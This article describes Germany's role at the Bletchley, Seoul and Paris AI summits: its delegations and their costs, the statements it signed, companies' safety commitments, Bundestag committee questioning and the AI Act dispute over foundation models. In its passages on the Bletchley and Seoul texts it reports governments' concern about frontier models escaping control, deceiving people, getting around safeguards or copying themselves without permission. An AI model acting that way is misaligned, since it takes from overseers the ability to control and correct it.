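# Germany at the international AI safety summits: Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

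## The three summits and who represented Germany

At the international AI safety summits, governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park, north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and the UK hosted the second, in Seoul and online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. France led the third with India, in Paris, on 10 and 11 February 2025. Germany took part in all three. Its vice-chancellor travelled to Bletchley. Its chancellor joined the Seoul leaders' session remotely and went to Paris in person, less than two weeks before an election.

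The Bletchley summit was mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two governments used the summit to announce AI safety institutes, state bodies that test such models and study their risks (some countries call them "security" institutes). Germany had no such body until August 2026, but it helped make the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The EU institutions were still negotiating the Act at the time of the summit, and it has been in force since August 2024.

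### From severe risks to investment

On 15 November 2023, Daniela Kluckert, a junior minister in Germany's Digital Ministry, briefed the Digital Committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. She said the British government had wanted an international discussion of the gravest risks from frontier AI and some agreement on them, but the talks had turned out much broader. The transcript of that session, Deutscher Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), also describes the format. On the first day, digital ministers from 28 countries met people from business, science and civil society. On the second day, heads of state and government, or their deputies, met in a small group, and the digital ministers met again separately.

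The division into two circles let China sit with the ministers without sitting with the leaders, and the hosts of the Seoul summit kept this arrangement, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS counts among Bletchley's practical results the British and American safety institutes and an international panel of experts that would report on the state of the science. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was to chair the panel, and Germany nominated Antonio Krüger of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

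The Seoul summit was smaller and was billed as a "mini summit". The leaders met by video on 21 May and the ministers in person the next day. The hosts kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusion. According to the programme in UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the first ministers' session dealt with the work of the national safety institutes and the interim report from Bengio's panel, and the second covered energy use, the labour market, disinformation and bias. South Korea's presidential office considered the wider agenda a gain. CSIS saw some merit in the opposite view, that the added topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive among many AI meetings.

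The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit. The Seoul summit's title no longer included the word "safety", and France called its own meeting the AI Action Summit. French officials had told CSIS in advance that safety would be one of five topics. At the summit, much of the attention went to investment. France secured pledges of more than 109 billion euros for its AI sector, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and a group of more than 60 European companies launched an initiative to spread AI through European industry. Observers quoted in heise online's *AI summit in Paris* thought that participants had paid less attention to the risks and preferred to discuss opportunities, for instance in medicine and climate research. BMZ Digital.Global's *AI Action Summit in Paris*, from the German development ministry's digital site, also describes a summit about the opportunities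 of AI and Europe's place in the competition for it, but doesn't criticize that focus.

### Responsibility for AI in Berlin

Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, was Chancellor during all three summits. He had formed his government with the Greens and the liberal FDP, and no single ministry was in charge of AI. Robert Habeck of the Greens, the Vice-Chancellor, ran the Economics Ministry. Volker Wissing, who had entered the cabinet for the FDP, ran the Digital Ministry, which also handled transport.

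Benjamin Brake, head of digital and data policy under Wissing, explained to the Digital Committee how the ministries divided the work. The Economics and Justice ministries led on the AI Act, while the Digital Ministry handled the G7 and G20 talks, mainly the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 had launched that process in 2023 under Japan's presidency, and it produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Brake said the government had a common position on AI regulation.

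The AfD, a right-wing opposition party, asked why Wissing had gone to Bletchley when, it wrote, the government's own website listed Economics, Labour and Research as the lead ministries for AI. It asked in a minor interpellation, a set of written questions from a Bundestag parliamentary group that the government must answer in writing. In its answer of January 2024, *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*, the federal government said only that it had chosen its representatives after internal consultation, taking responsibilities and schedules into account. Brake's account to the committee explains the choice better, since a summit on international AI policy was close to the G7 work that Wissing's ministry was already doing.

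### The delegation at Bletchley Park

The same written answer is the most detailed record of Germany's presence at any of the three summits. On 1 November Wissing led a delegation of four (one woman and three men), and on 2 November Habeck led a delegation of twelve (five women and seven men). Neither included anyone from outside government. The Labour and Research ministries did not attend because the government considered that research questions and the effects of AI on working life were not central to the conference.

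Habeck attended both as Economics Minister and as Vice-Chancellor standing in for Scholz, which gave him Germany's seat among the leaders. Wissing took part in the ministers' programme on the first day. Kluckert told the committee that he and Brake had represented the ministry on both days, but Brake, who was there, said he had stood in for Wissing on the second day.

Daniela Brönstrup, head of digital and innovation policy at the Economics Ministry, had prepared the talks as "sherpa" (the official who does the groundwork for a leader's summit), with Brake as deputy sherpa. Brönstrup accompanied Habeck to the leaders' meeting and spoke one-to-one with Bengio.

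The EU collected its member states' positions on the final declaration and negotiated for them, Kluckert said, and the participating countries had settled the text before the Bletchley summit began. Germany did not bargain over it directly with countries such as China, Saudi Arabia or Brazil, and the German delegation held no bilateral talks with Chinese representatives. The ministers therefore went to Bletchley for discussions and to be present at the agreement, and most of Germany's influence on the wording must have come through the EU beforehand.

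Wissing met with company representatives on his day at the summit. He spoke with Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, about the Hiroshima Process, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He also discussed international AI governance with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on the sidelines of the conference. The talks led to no joint measures. Habeck held no formal talks with foreign companies at the summit.

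The AfD had asked about costs too, and the Bundesregierung gave them to the cent:

| Item | Cost in euros |
|---|---:|
| Economics Ministry delegation, outward flight on a government aircraft | 34,703.47 |
| Economics Ministry delegation, return on scheduled flights, and accommodation | 6,840.70 |
| Digital Ministry delegation, scheduled flights both ways, and accommodation | 7,003.34 |
| Total | 48,547.51 |

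The one government flight accounts for more than 70 per cent of the total, and for about 12.5 of the roughly 14.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide that the government reported for the delegation's flights. Attributing all of this to the summit would be a little unfair, because Habeck stayed until 3 November for talks with the British ministers Claire Coutinho, on energy, and Kemi Badenoch, on business and trade.

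### Seoul: the Chancellor on screen, a state secretary on the spot

Germany's part in the Seoul summit is much less documented. The leaders' session ran online from 8:30 to 10:12 in the evening, Japanese time, according to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2024), which was early afternoon in Berlin. Scholz took part. *President Yoon*, a South Korean news report on the session in The Asia Business Daily, lists him alongside Emmanuel Macron, Justin Trudeau and the American Vice-President, Kamala Harris. *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (Italian Government, 2024) also lists Germany's leader as a participant.

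Neither account reports what Scholz said or whether he spoke live. He may well have sent a recording, since the format allowed it and the prime ministers of Japan and Italy contributed by video message. His participation therefore shows that the Chancellery lent the summit his name and rank, but not how much attention he gave it.

The official participants list for the ministers' day, also titled *AI Seoul Summit* (UK Government, 2024), includes Germany among 20 governments but names no individuals. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that Nishida met Stefan Schnorr, who as a state secretary in Wissing's ministry ranked directly below the minister. They discussed the future of the Hiroshima Process and the outcomes of the summit. The release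 does not place Schnorr in the ministers' session, but he is the most likely person to have represented Germany there, because his ministry was responsible for the G7 process and the release mentions no German minister.

The participants list also includes no German company or research institute. It does include the large American developers, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

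### Paris: a chancellor without a majority

Paris was the only one of the three summits that Germany's head of government attended in person. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *AI meets public administration* (2025) states that Scholz represented the country. By then he had lost a confidence vote in the Bundestag, held in December 2024, by 207 votes to 394 with 116 abstentions, as Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, reported. The FDP, no longer in the coalition, voted against him. The election was due on 23 February, thirteen days after the Paris summit opened.

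The timing also limited his attendance. On Monday, 10 February, Scholz called for more private investment in European AI before he joined the conference, the German news agency dpa reported on European Newsroom. The European Commission's *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné* (2025) lists a meeting with company heads at the Élysée Palace and a working dinner for European leaders that day, but does not mention Scholz. The leaders' plenary was on Tuesday, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*.

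Scholz was in Berlin that Tuesday. Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 212. Sitzung* (2025) lists him as the first speaker in a debate on the situation in Germany. He probably attended the summit on Monday and missed all or most of Tuesday's plenary. None of the sources here place him in a particular session or identify who represented Germany in the plenary.

The Paris summit was much larger than its predecessors, with around 1,500 participants from about 100 countries. They included the American Vice-President, JD Vance, India's Prime Minister, Narendra Modi, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. German business was more visible than in Seoul. Deutsche Bank, Lufthansa, Siemens and Volkswagen had joined an industry alliance called the EU AI Champions Initiative. According to the news agency dpa, more than 20 international investors had earmarked 150 billion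 euros for AI projects in Europe over five years. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior attributes the same sum to the alliance of companies, which makes industry's commitment sound larger.

In the week around the summit, staff from Germany's Interior Ministry, the federal government's IT centre and the development ministry's data lab took part in a hackathon with colleagues from France, Canada and the United Kingdom. The German staff were interested in releasing government documents, for example after freedom of information requests. Participants worked on a prototype called TrustRelease, which uses language models to check files for personal or other sensitive data, so that an official can decide what to release. This work applied AI to public administration, whereas Britain had started the summit series to address severe risks from AI.

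Scholz's official farewell, a military tattoo in Berlin, took place on 5 May 2025, according to the Federal President's diary (Bundespräsidialamt, *Teilnahme am Großen Zapfenstreich*, 2025). Merz became Chancellor that month, and Habeck and Wissing left office. His government separated digital affairs from transport and gave them to a new Digital Ministry under Karsten Wildberger. *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*, from the German Federal Chancellery, describes a digital summit that Merz soon held jointly with France on European independence in technology. The new government was responsible for Germany's representation when the AI summit series moved to India in February 2026.

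## What Germany signed, and what German companies did not

Germany backed all five of the main statements that governments agreed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. China did not join three of them, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the last one.

| Statement | Date | Backed by | China | US and UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
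| Safety testing statement | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | No | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, with the Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes |
| Paris Statement | February 2025 | 57 countries, the European Commission and other organisations | Yes | No |

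The word "signed" applies only loosely to the two Bletchley texts. The Bletchley Declaration ends with a list of the "countries represented". The safety testing statement is a chair's statement, in which the British hosts recorded what the participants had agreed.

None of the five texts is a treaty. The Council of the EU's *Bericht an den Rat und Ersuchen* (2024), a paper on approving the EU's signature at Seoul, classes all the government texts of that summit as non-binding instruments. The Bletchley and Paris texts lack the usual features of a binding agreement, such as a ratification procedure or a way to settle disputes. Article 59 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires the Bundestag to consent to important treaties by statute. Because the summit statements are not treaties, the government could agree to them without a vote.

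People who want a government to act can still quote a non-binding text to its ministers, but how much this helps depends on the text's verbs. A government that "affirms" something states a belief, while one that "supports" something approves of an activity that may be someone else's. Governments use "intend" and "plan" to announce their own actions. The firmest expressions in these texts are "resolve" and "are committed to".

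### Bletchley: cooperation and testing

The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of the five statements that both China and the United States backed. The countries accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or by accident (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and models that escape control because they don't behave as people intended.

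The pledges are milder than this diagnosis. The countries "resolve" to cooperate, to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety and to keep talking. On frontier risks, they resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Their agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and for each country to develop its own policies to match, while recognising that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

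The Bletchley Declaration committed Germany to little that the EU was not already doing. It mentions classifying risks as one possible approach, which is how the AI Act works, and the EU may well have influenced that passage during the negotiations. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

The UK government's statement *Safety Testing* (2023) is more specific. In it, the participants agree that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release, including tests for capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety. The governments recognise that they have an "increasing role" in ensuring that outside evaluators examine models developed in their countries. They also "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability for testing".

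The last of these is the closest Germany came at Bletchley to promising action of its own. "Plan" is a stronger verb than "support", and the money is public. But "depending on their circumstances" lets each government decide how much to spend and when, and a government could read it as permission to spend nothing. The main duty to have models evaluated also falls on the countries that develop them, which in 2023 meant mainly the United States. Germany stood to gain more from another passage, in which governments plan to share test results with countries where a model will be used. Only the UK announced a concrete contribution in the statement itself, its new AI Safety Institute.

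One German intervention on wording is on record from the leaders' day. Anna Christmann, the Economics Ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, told the Digital Committee that Habeck had pressed for the leaders' summary to mention the opportunities of AI right at the start, according to the Bundestag transcript. She did not specify which document she meant. If it was the testing statement, the result is probably the sentence near the top about AI's "great potential for the economy and society", which changes the emphasis but not the undertakings.

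### Seoul: what "create or expand" required

The *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) came from the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement. In its fourth paragraph, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts of the participants" to "create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions", including supervisory bodies.

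The paragraph did not oblige Germany to found an institute. The leaders expressed support for work already under way, so Germany could comply by approving of the British and American institutes. If it wanted to do something itself, it could choose a research programme or a supervisory authority instead, and every EU member state would soon need authorities to enforce the AI Act anyway. These alternatives made the paragraph easy to accept for governments that neither had nor wanted an institute.

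The rest of the Seoul package put some practical pressure on governments without an institute. In the Statement of Intent annexed to the declaration, the leaders "commend" work to create public or government-backed institutions and express a "shared ambition" to build an international network for the science of AI safety. Possible steps include exchanging information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and creating evaluations together. A country without an institute can endorse all this, but it then has to find somebody else to do the technical work.

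The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued the next day, goes a little further. The ministers "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets" through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". The word "our" implies that each country has an institution of some kind. The statement does not oblige countries to create one, but it gave anyone in Berlin who wanted a German institute a good argument.

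Of the five texts, the Ministerial Statement also describes the risks in the most detail. The ministers recognise that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. They plan to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without countermeasures. Proposals were to be ready for consideration before the Paris summit, and few other items in the five texts have anything like a deadline.

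Even so, the ministers used their firmest language on subjects other than safety. They "are committed" to giving small companies and universities access to AI resources and to promoting AI education, but on safety they mostly "recognize", "acknowledge" and "plan". The text would have suited a government that signed mainly for the innovation chapter.

The UK Government's participants list for Seoul includes China's government, but no Chinese minister adopted the statement. Eight countries adopted it without appearing on the list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. They may have taken part remotely or joined afterwards, so a country's name under a summit text is weak evidence that anyone from its government attended in person.

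### How the EU negotiated

Germany could influence these texts directly, as a participant, and through the EU, which was also a party to them. For Bletchley, the government described only the EU route. When the Green MP Tobias Bacherle asked which priorities Germany had taken into the negotiations, Kluckert did not name any.

The procedure before Seoul is better documented, and it was fast. On 8 May 2024 the European Commission asked the Council, where the member states' governments meet, for permission to sign the leaders' declaration, the ministers' statement and the Statement of Intent on the EU's behalf. The same day it showed drafts to the Council's working party on telecommunications and the information society. National delegations could discuss them there and comment in writing. The Commission submitted revised versions on 13 May.

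The member states' ambassadors were then to recommend approval as an "A item", which ministers adopt without debate, at a Council meeting on 21 May, the day of the Seoul leaders' session. The Commission could still accept late changes that did not affect the content and purpose of the EU's positions. It had merged two stages of the usual approval process because, it said, the organisers had told it late that they wanted the documents signed.

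Germany therefore had five days to comment on the drafts through this channel, as one of 27 member states. The Council of the EU paper records that the final versions took account of delegations' comments, but not which country asked for what. The paper covers only the EU's signature, but Germany also agreed to the declaration and the Ministerial Statement in its own name, and may have commented directly to the British and Korean hosts. The final wording does not show a specifically German position.

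### Paris: a broad text and two absences

The Paris Statement has a much longer list of supporters. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists 57 states, not counting a duplicate entry for Estonia. Germany appears by name and again in the entry for the European Commission, which adds "and the 27 member states" in brackets. China and India signed, as did organisations such as UNESCO and Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models. The United Kingdom, which founded the summit series, and the United States, which has the leading AI developers, both declined to sign.

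The Paris statement's priorities include access to AI for poorer countries, open and trustworthy systems, competitive markets, jobs, sustainability and international coordination. One short paragraph covers safety. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there and undertake to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", roughly meaning disinformation. The statement does not mention frontier AI, safety institutes or the thresholds for severe risk on which the ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals by the Paris summit.

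Anyone who considered the catastrophic risks urgent could see this as a retreat, and Germany accepted it. But the Paris Statement does not withdraw the earlier texts, so Germany could support both without contradiction. With so many signatories, a German refusal would have been more unusual than its signature.

In Paris, Germany was one of nine founding members of a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, with Chile, Finland, France, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The platform is meant to connect scattered public and private projects and support work on data, computing power, auditing and training. This is closer to development policy than to testing frontier models, although the auditing work could overlap with such testing.

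### What the companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are separate from the government texts and in some respects firmer. Sixteen companies agreed to them on the first day of the Seoul summit. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the severe risks of its frontier models, such as misuse by criminals or hostile states. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and describe how the company will stay below them. Each company also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't stay below the thresholds.

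The companies set the thresholds themselves, with advice from "trusted actors" that could include their home governments, and were to publish them before the Paris summit. The scheme's main weakness is that a company wanting to release a model also decides what would count as too dangerous to release, and no outside body can overrule it. In the Seoul Declaration, the governments only "note" the commitments.

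The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Mistral, from Paris, was the only EU company. More organisations, including the Chinese developer MiniMax, had joined by February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). No German company is recorded among them.

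The German government therefore had no domestic signatory to advise on thresholds. It could read the frameworks of American or French companies like anyone else, but the commitments gave it no special standing with those companies.

### Aleph Alpha, the obvious candidate

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019 and once regarded as Germany's answer to OpenAI, was the German company most likely to sign. Joana Cotar, an MP without a parliamentary group, told the Digital Committee that Bengio suspected Germany of protecting the company as a "national champion" in the negotiations on the AI Act. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees from the day before the first summit, includes Aleph Alpha and Helsing, a defence technology company from Munich. Neither was among the ten companies in the safety testing statement.

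Both are also missing from the Seoul participants list, and Aleph Alpha doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it did not sign. One possible reason is that it gave up developing large language models and turned to specialised applications for businesses, according to a news report reproduced by Infinity Compliance. A company that doesn't build frontier models has little to put in a frontier safety framework. But the same report compares the new strategy to that of Cohere, a Canadian company that also concentrates on business customers, and Cohere signed. Another possible reason is that nobody pressed Aleph Alpha to sign because it was not at the summit.

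Cohere now plans to take over Aleph Alpha. The two companies announced on 24 April 2026 that they intended to join forces, and the Schwarz Group, a German retail group that owns Lidl and has invested in Aleph Alpha, promised 500 million euros in financing, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). Germany's Digital Ministry welcomed the deal, and the government plans to be an "anchor customer", according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*.

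The companies call the deal a merger, but it looks more like a takeover because Cohere's owners are expected to get about 90 per cent of the shares and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent. A source close to the deal also described it as a takeover to the Canadian news site BetaKit. Soltys (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the companies reached a formal agreement in September. The combined company is to keep the name Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Regulators still had to approve the deal, which the companies expected to close before the end of the year.

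Once the deal closes, a company with one of its two headquarters in Germany will be a signatory to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It will inherit that status from a Canadian company that signed in 2024, when Aleph Alpha did not sign at Seoul.

### Signatures and conduct

The companies' later record is a reason not to read too much into any of these lists. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the promised frameworks on its page *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices. Earlier, at Bletchley, four large developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer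 Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

It is harder to show that a government broke its commitments, because the governments made fewer that anyone could check. Germany's signatures show that its government accepted certain wording on a certain date. That wording included the Bletchley passage on catastrophic harm and the Seoul passage on models that evade oversight, so no later minister could fairly say these risks were new to the German government. Its speeches and budgets are better evidence of whether it considered them urgent.

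Germany's missing signature on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is just as hard to interpret. Macron presented the declaration, which covers evaluating frontier models and sharing warnings about serious incidents, on 9 November 2026. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) says that it builds on the Seoul commitments, among other things. Six countries signed at first. The next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, now including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but still not Germany.

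Indifference probably doesn't explain why Germany had not signed the Paris Call. In September Merz and 17 other heads of state or government had signed an appeal for binding AI standards, taz reported in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). A few days later Foreign Minister Johann Wadephul criticised the AI companies' voluntary commitments and called for better testing before release, according to n-tv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026). The Paris Call relies heavily on voluntary promises and sets no shared limits on risk, which the French safety group CeSIA criticised, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Berlin may have found the text too weak, or may only have been slow, since the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes it as open to new endorsements. One German company, the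 Freiburg image-model developer Black Forest Labs, had already signed.

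## What ministers argued, and how the Bundestag questioned them

The summit texts don't show which country argued for what. For Bletchley, the best source on Germany's arguments is the Digital Committee's public session of 15 November 2023. The two ministries shared five minutes for their report, and the parliamentary groups then had two rounds of three minutes each. According to the Bundestag transcript, the committee was also debating a motion on the AI Act from the conservative CDU/CSU, the largest opposition group, so MPs switched between the summit and the Act.

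### Opportunities alongside risks

Kluckert said the government had wanted countries to regulate AI but avoid a race to regulate, so they should coordinate internationally and keep the opportunities in view. Wissing had said more bluntly at the summit that there must be no "competition for the strictest regulation", because it would cause massive economic disadvantages. The AfD quoted the remark from the Süddeutsche Zeitung in its written questions to the government. Wissing's emphasis on economic damage suggests that he mainly wanted lighter rules, although the worry about a race could, on its own, equally support strict rules if every country adopted them.

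Habeck made a similar argument when he arrived in Britain on 2 November. He said AI was primarily a major opportunity, citing early warning systems and the detection of diseases. The EU wanted to regulate how people used AI because they could misuse it, but did not aim to restrict the technology itself, according to Meta.mk's *Germany's Habeck*, which draws on a dpa report. The German government was making the same distinction in the negotiations on the AI Act, where it had legal consequences.

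In the committee, Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP complained that the summit had reached only a minimal consensus, and asked how much the participants had talked about opportunities. Brake replied that his ministry had pushed beforehand for opportunities to be discussed. The ministers' programme on the second day included a session on them, in which Germany stressed health care. But Brake conceded that the summit had concentrated on risks, including some that might lie much further in the future. In a comment for the research institute ZEW, the economist Irene Bertschek was less critical than Mordhorst, calling the Bletchley Declaration about as concrete as one could expect from so many different countries.

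Habeck also raised open source, meaning AI models that developers release for anyone to use and modify. Brönstrup told the committee that Habeck had done so because open source offers openness but can also let in security threats. The scientists at the summit disagreed sharply on the issue, and the governments reached no joint position. Brönstrup expected the new expert panel to take it up. Habeck's decision to raise open source is the clearest example on record of a German minister personally raising a safety problem at Bletchley.

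Tabea Rößner of the Greens, who chaired the committee, raised the opposite concern about open source. She mentioned an open letter from organisations that had taken part in the summit and a recent order on AI by the American president. She said many people feared that such measures would favour companies with closed models. Christmann answered only that the discussion had begun.

### Questions from the parties

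Parsa Marvi of the SPD, Scholz's party, asked about civil society groups' criticism that the declaration dealt mainly with distant risks and too little with present ones. According to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), groups invited to the summit had asked governments to "prioritize regulation that addresses well established harms", and trade unions had made a similar appeal. Christmann partly agreed. She said it was right to look at frontier AI because more was coming, but that governments also had to watch the effects of current models closely and that international talks should cover them.

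Among present harms, MPs pressed hardest on facial recognition. The government wanted the AI Act to ban real-time biometric identification but allow it afterwards on recorded footage. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left asked whether "afterwards" began a minute later, half an hour later or the next day. Malte Büttner of the Justice Ministry said it began once the recording was complete, and that investigators would then be looking for a particular person in a particular case.

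Domscheit-Berg was not satisfied. She argued that police could store footage of every demonstration and check it against a database of suspects the next day, and that everyone else in the footage would be caught up in the search. Büttner admitted that the Act could not fully prevent this, because it did not regulate video surveillance as such. He said that serious intrusions in Germany would need a judge's approval. Armand Zorn, whose party, the SPD, was in the governing coalition, dropped his prepared questions to press the same point, and complained that Büttner had not answered him.

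Nobody asked directly about biological weapons or models escaping human control, although these were among the dangers that had led Britain to call the summit. The MPs may have found such risks too remote, or may have preferred to use their few minutes on a law that was weeks from agreement.

The Greens' other main concern was the number of forums. Rößner listed the G7, the United Nations and now the summit, and thought it difficult to tie them all together. Her colleague Tobias Bacherle said that Britain had "opened another party", and regretted that such meetings were always a little focused on risk. Christmann thought the number of forums was a good sign for now, because it showed that world leaders had recognised AI's importance. But she said that the talks would have to produce more concrete results, and that the UN had the advantage of giving nearly every country a seat.

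Catarina dos Santos-Wintz of the CDU/CSU asked what else the government would have liked from the summit, besides more attention to opportunities. Kluckert named nothing else. Brake added that the many bilateral meetings had been especially valuable, particularly those about the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.

Both the SPD and the CDU/CSU asked about China. Marvi asked what the government thought of closer cooperation with China on AI safety. Kluckert pointed out that Britain alone had chosen the guests, but she welcomed having all the important AI countries take part, as long as any common rules rested on democratic values. Dos Santos-Wintz asked how the government had perceived China at the summit and why China had not joined the safety testing statement. China was absent on the second day, according to Inquirer's *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*. Kluckert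 did not answer the question and mentioned only the lack of bilateral talks.

Barbara Benkstein of the AfD quoted Wissing's warning about strict regulation and asked how the government would make the AI Act friendlier to business. Christmann mentioned "sandboxes", supervised environments in which companies can try out AI systems. She said the Act should protect people against certain basic risks but above all create a good environment for AI companies in Europe. Her position was close to what the CDU/CSU wanted. Mordhorst also praised much of the CDU/CSU's motion but objected that it neglected civil rights. The coalition parties and the Left voted the motion down in the committee, and the AfD abstained.

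### Foundation models in the AI Act

The sharpest disagreement that month was about foundation models, which are large AI models, including frontier models, that companies can adapt to many purposes. The European Parliament and the EU member states were negotiating whether the AI Act should put binding duties on the developers of these models or only on those who use them for particular purposes.

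Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU told the committee that 73 per cent of large models came from the United States and 15 per cent from China. He thought getting more models developed in Europe was more important than regulating the few that existed. The press had reported that Germany and France were resisting stricter rules, and he asked what the government wanted.

Christmann said the position was very clear and that the Act should separate the development of a model from its application. Developers would have to be transparent and provide some general information about their models, while the core rules of the Act would apply to applications. A company that builds a general language model would mainly have to document it, but a company that uses the model to select job applicants would have to meet the stricter requirements. In its written answer of January 2024, the Bundesregierung justified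 this approach by saying that the Act was product regulation and that rules should apply where risks actually arise.

This argument is reasonable for recruitment software, where the harm depends on how an employer uses the model, but it is much weaker for the risks in the Bletchley Declaration. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon, or that can evade its developers' control, is dangerous before any other company builds a product on it, and its developer is best placed to find and fix the problem. Two weeks before the committee met, Germany had accepted at Bletchley that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but in Brussels it wanted to ask their developers for little more than information.

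Yoshua Bengio seems to have seen the problem similarly. Joana Cotar told the committee that his suspicion about Aleph Alpha was part of a wider fear that Germany, France and other member states wanted to "torpedo" the negotiations over general-purpose AI. The wording is Cotar's and may be harsher than his. Christmann replied that Germany was trying to move the talks forward and wanted a reliable law quickly, along with the best conditions for those developing AI models in Europe. She said this was the government's position "and no other". She therefore rejected the charge of sabotage but partly confirmed the motive, since helping European developers was an openly stated aim. Cotar also asked whether the government had discussed this with Bengio at the summit. Brönstrup did not say what she and Bengio had discussed.

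German industry supported the government. Two days after the session, the German and French industry federations BDI and MEDEF wrote to the negotiators to oppose a two-tier system of rules for foundation models and general-purpose AI, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). At the government's digital summit, apparently the one held the following week, Habeck and Wissing also spoke firmly against restricting the basic technology. Civil society representatives there called for strict rules, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Controversy at digital summit on AI*.

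Critics included the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who described "fundamental opposition" by Germany, France and Italy to binding regulation of foundation models at a press briefing on 7 December, transcribed by the Science Media Center (2023). He thought self-regulation would fail because a company can leave a voluntary scheme whenever it likes, as Twitter did under Elon Musk, and regulators then have no power over it. Bavaria's digital minister instead accused the federal government of failing to negotiate constructively and warned against both a long delay and overregulation, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung.

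Hacker expected the three governments to lose, and they largely did. The negotiators reached a political agreement in early December, and the final Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with additional duties for developers of the most capable ones. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023) shows that the Digital Committee had the result on its agenda on 13 December, with Wissing as a guest for another item. After the Act came into force the following August, Wissing told dpa that he considered it important but would have liked "a more innovation-friendly regulation", according to Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing*.

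### The written answer of January 2024

The AfD's minor interpellation of 8 December 2023 contained 20 questions, and the government replied on 22 January. The government called the Bletchley summit an important milestone and a success. It said the aim had been to exchange views with other countries on ways of controlling risks and to agree on some first common approaches to governing AI, and that the Bletchley Declaration had achieved this.

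The summit could hardly have failed by that standard, because the text was already settled and Germany had reached its stated goal at about the time Wissing arrived. The AfD had asked for a measure of how well the German representatives had negotiated, but the answer does not contain one.

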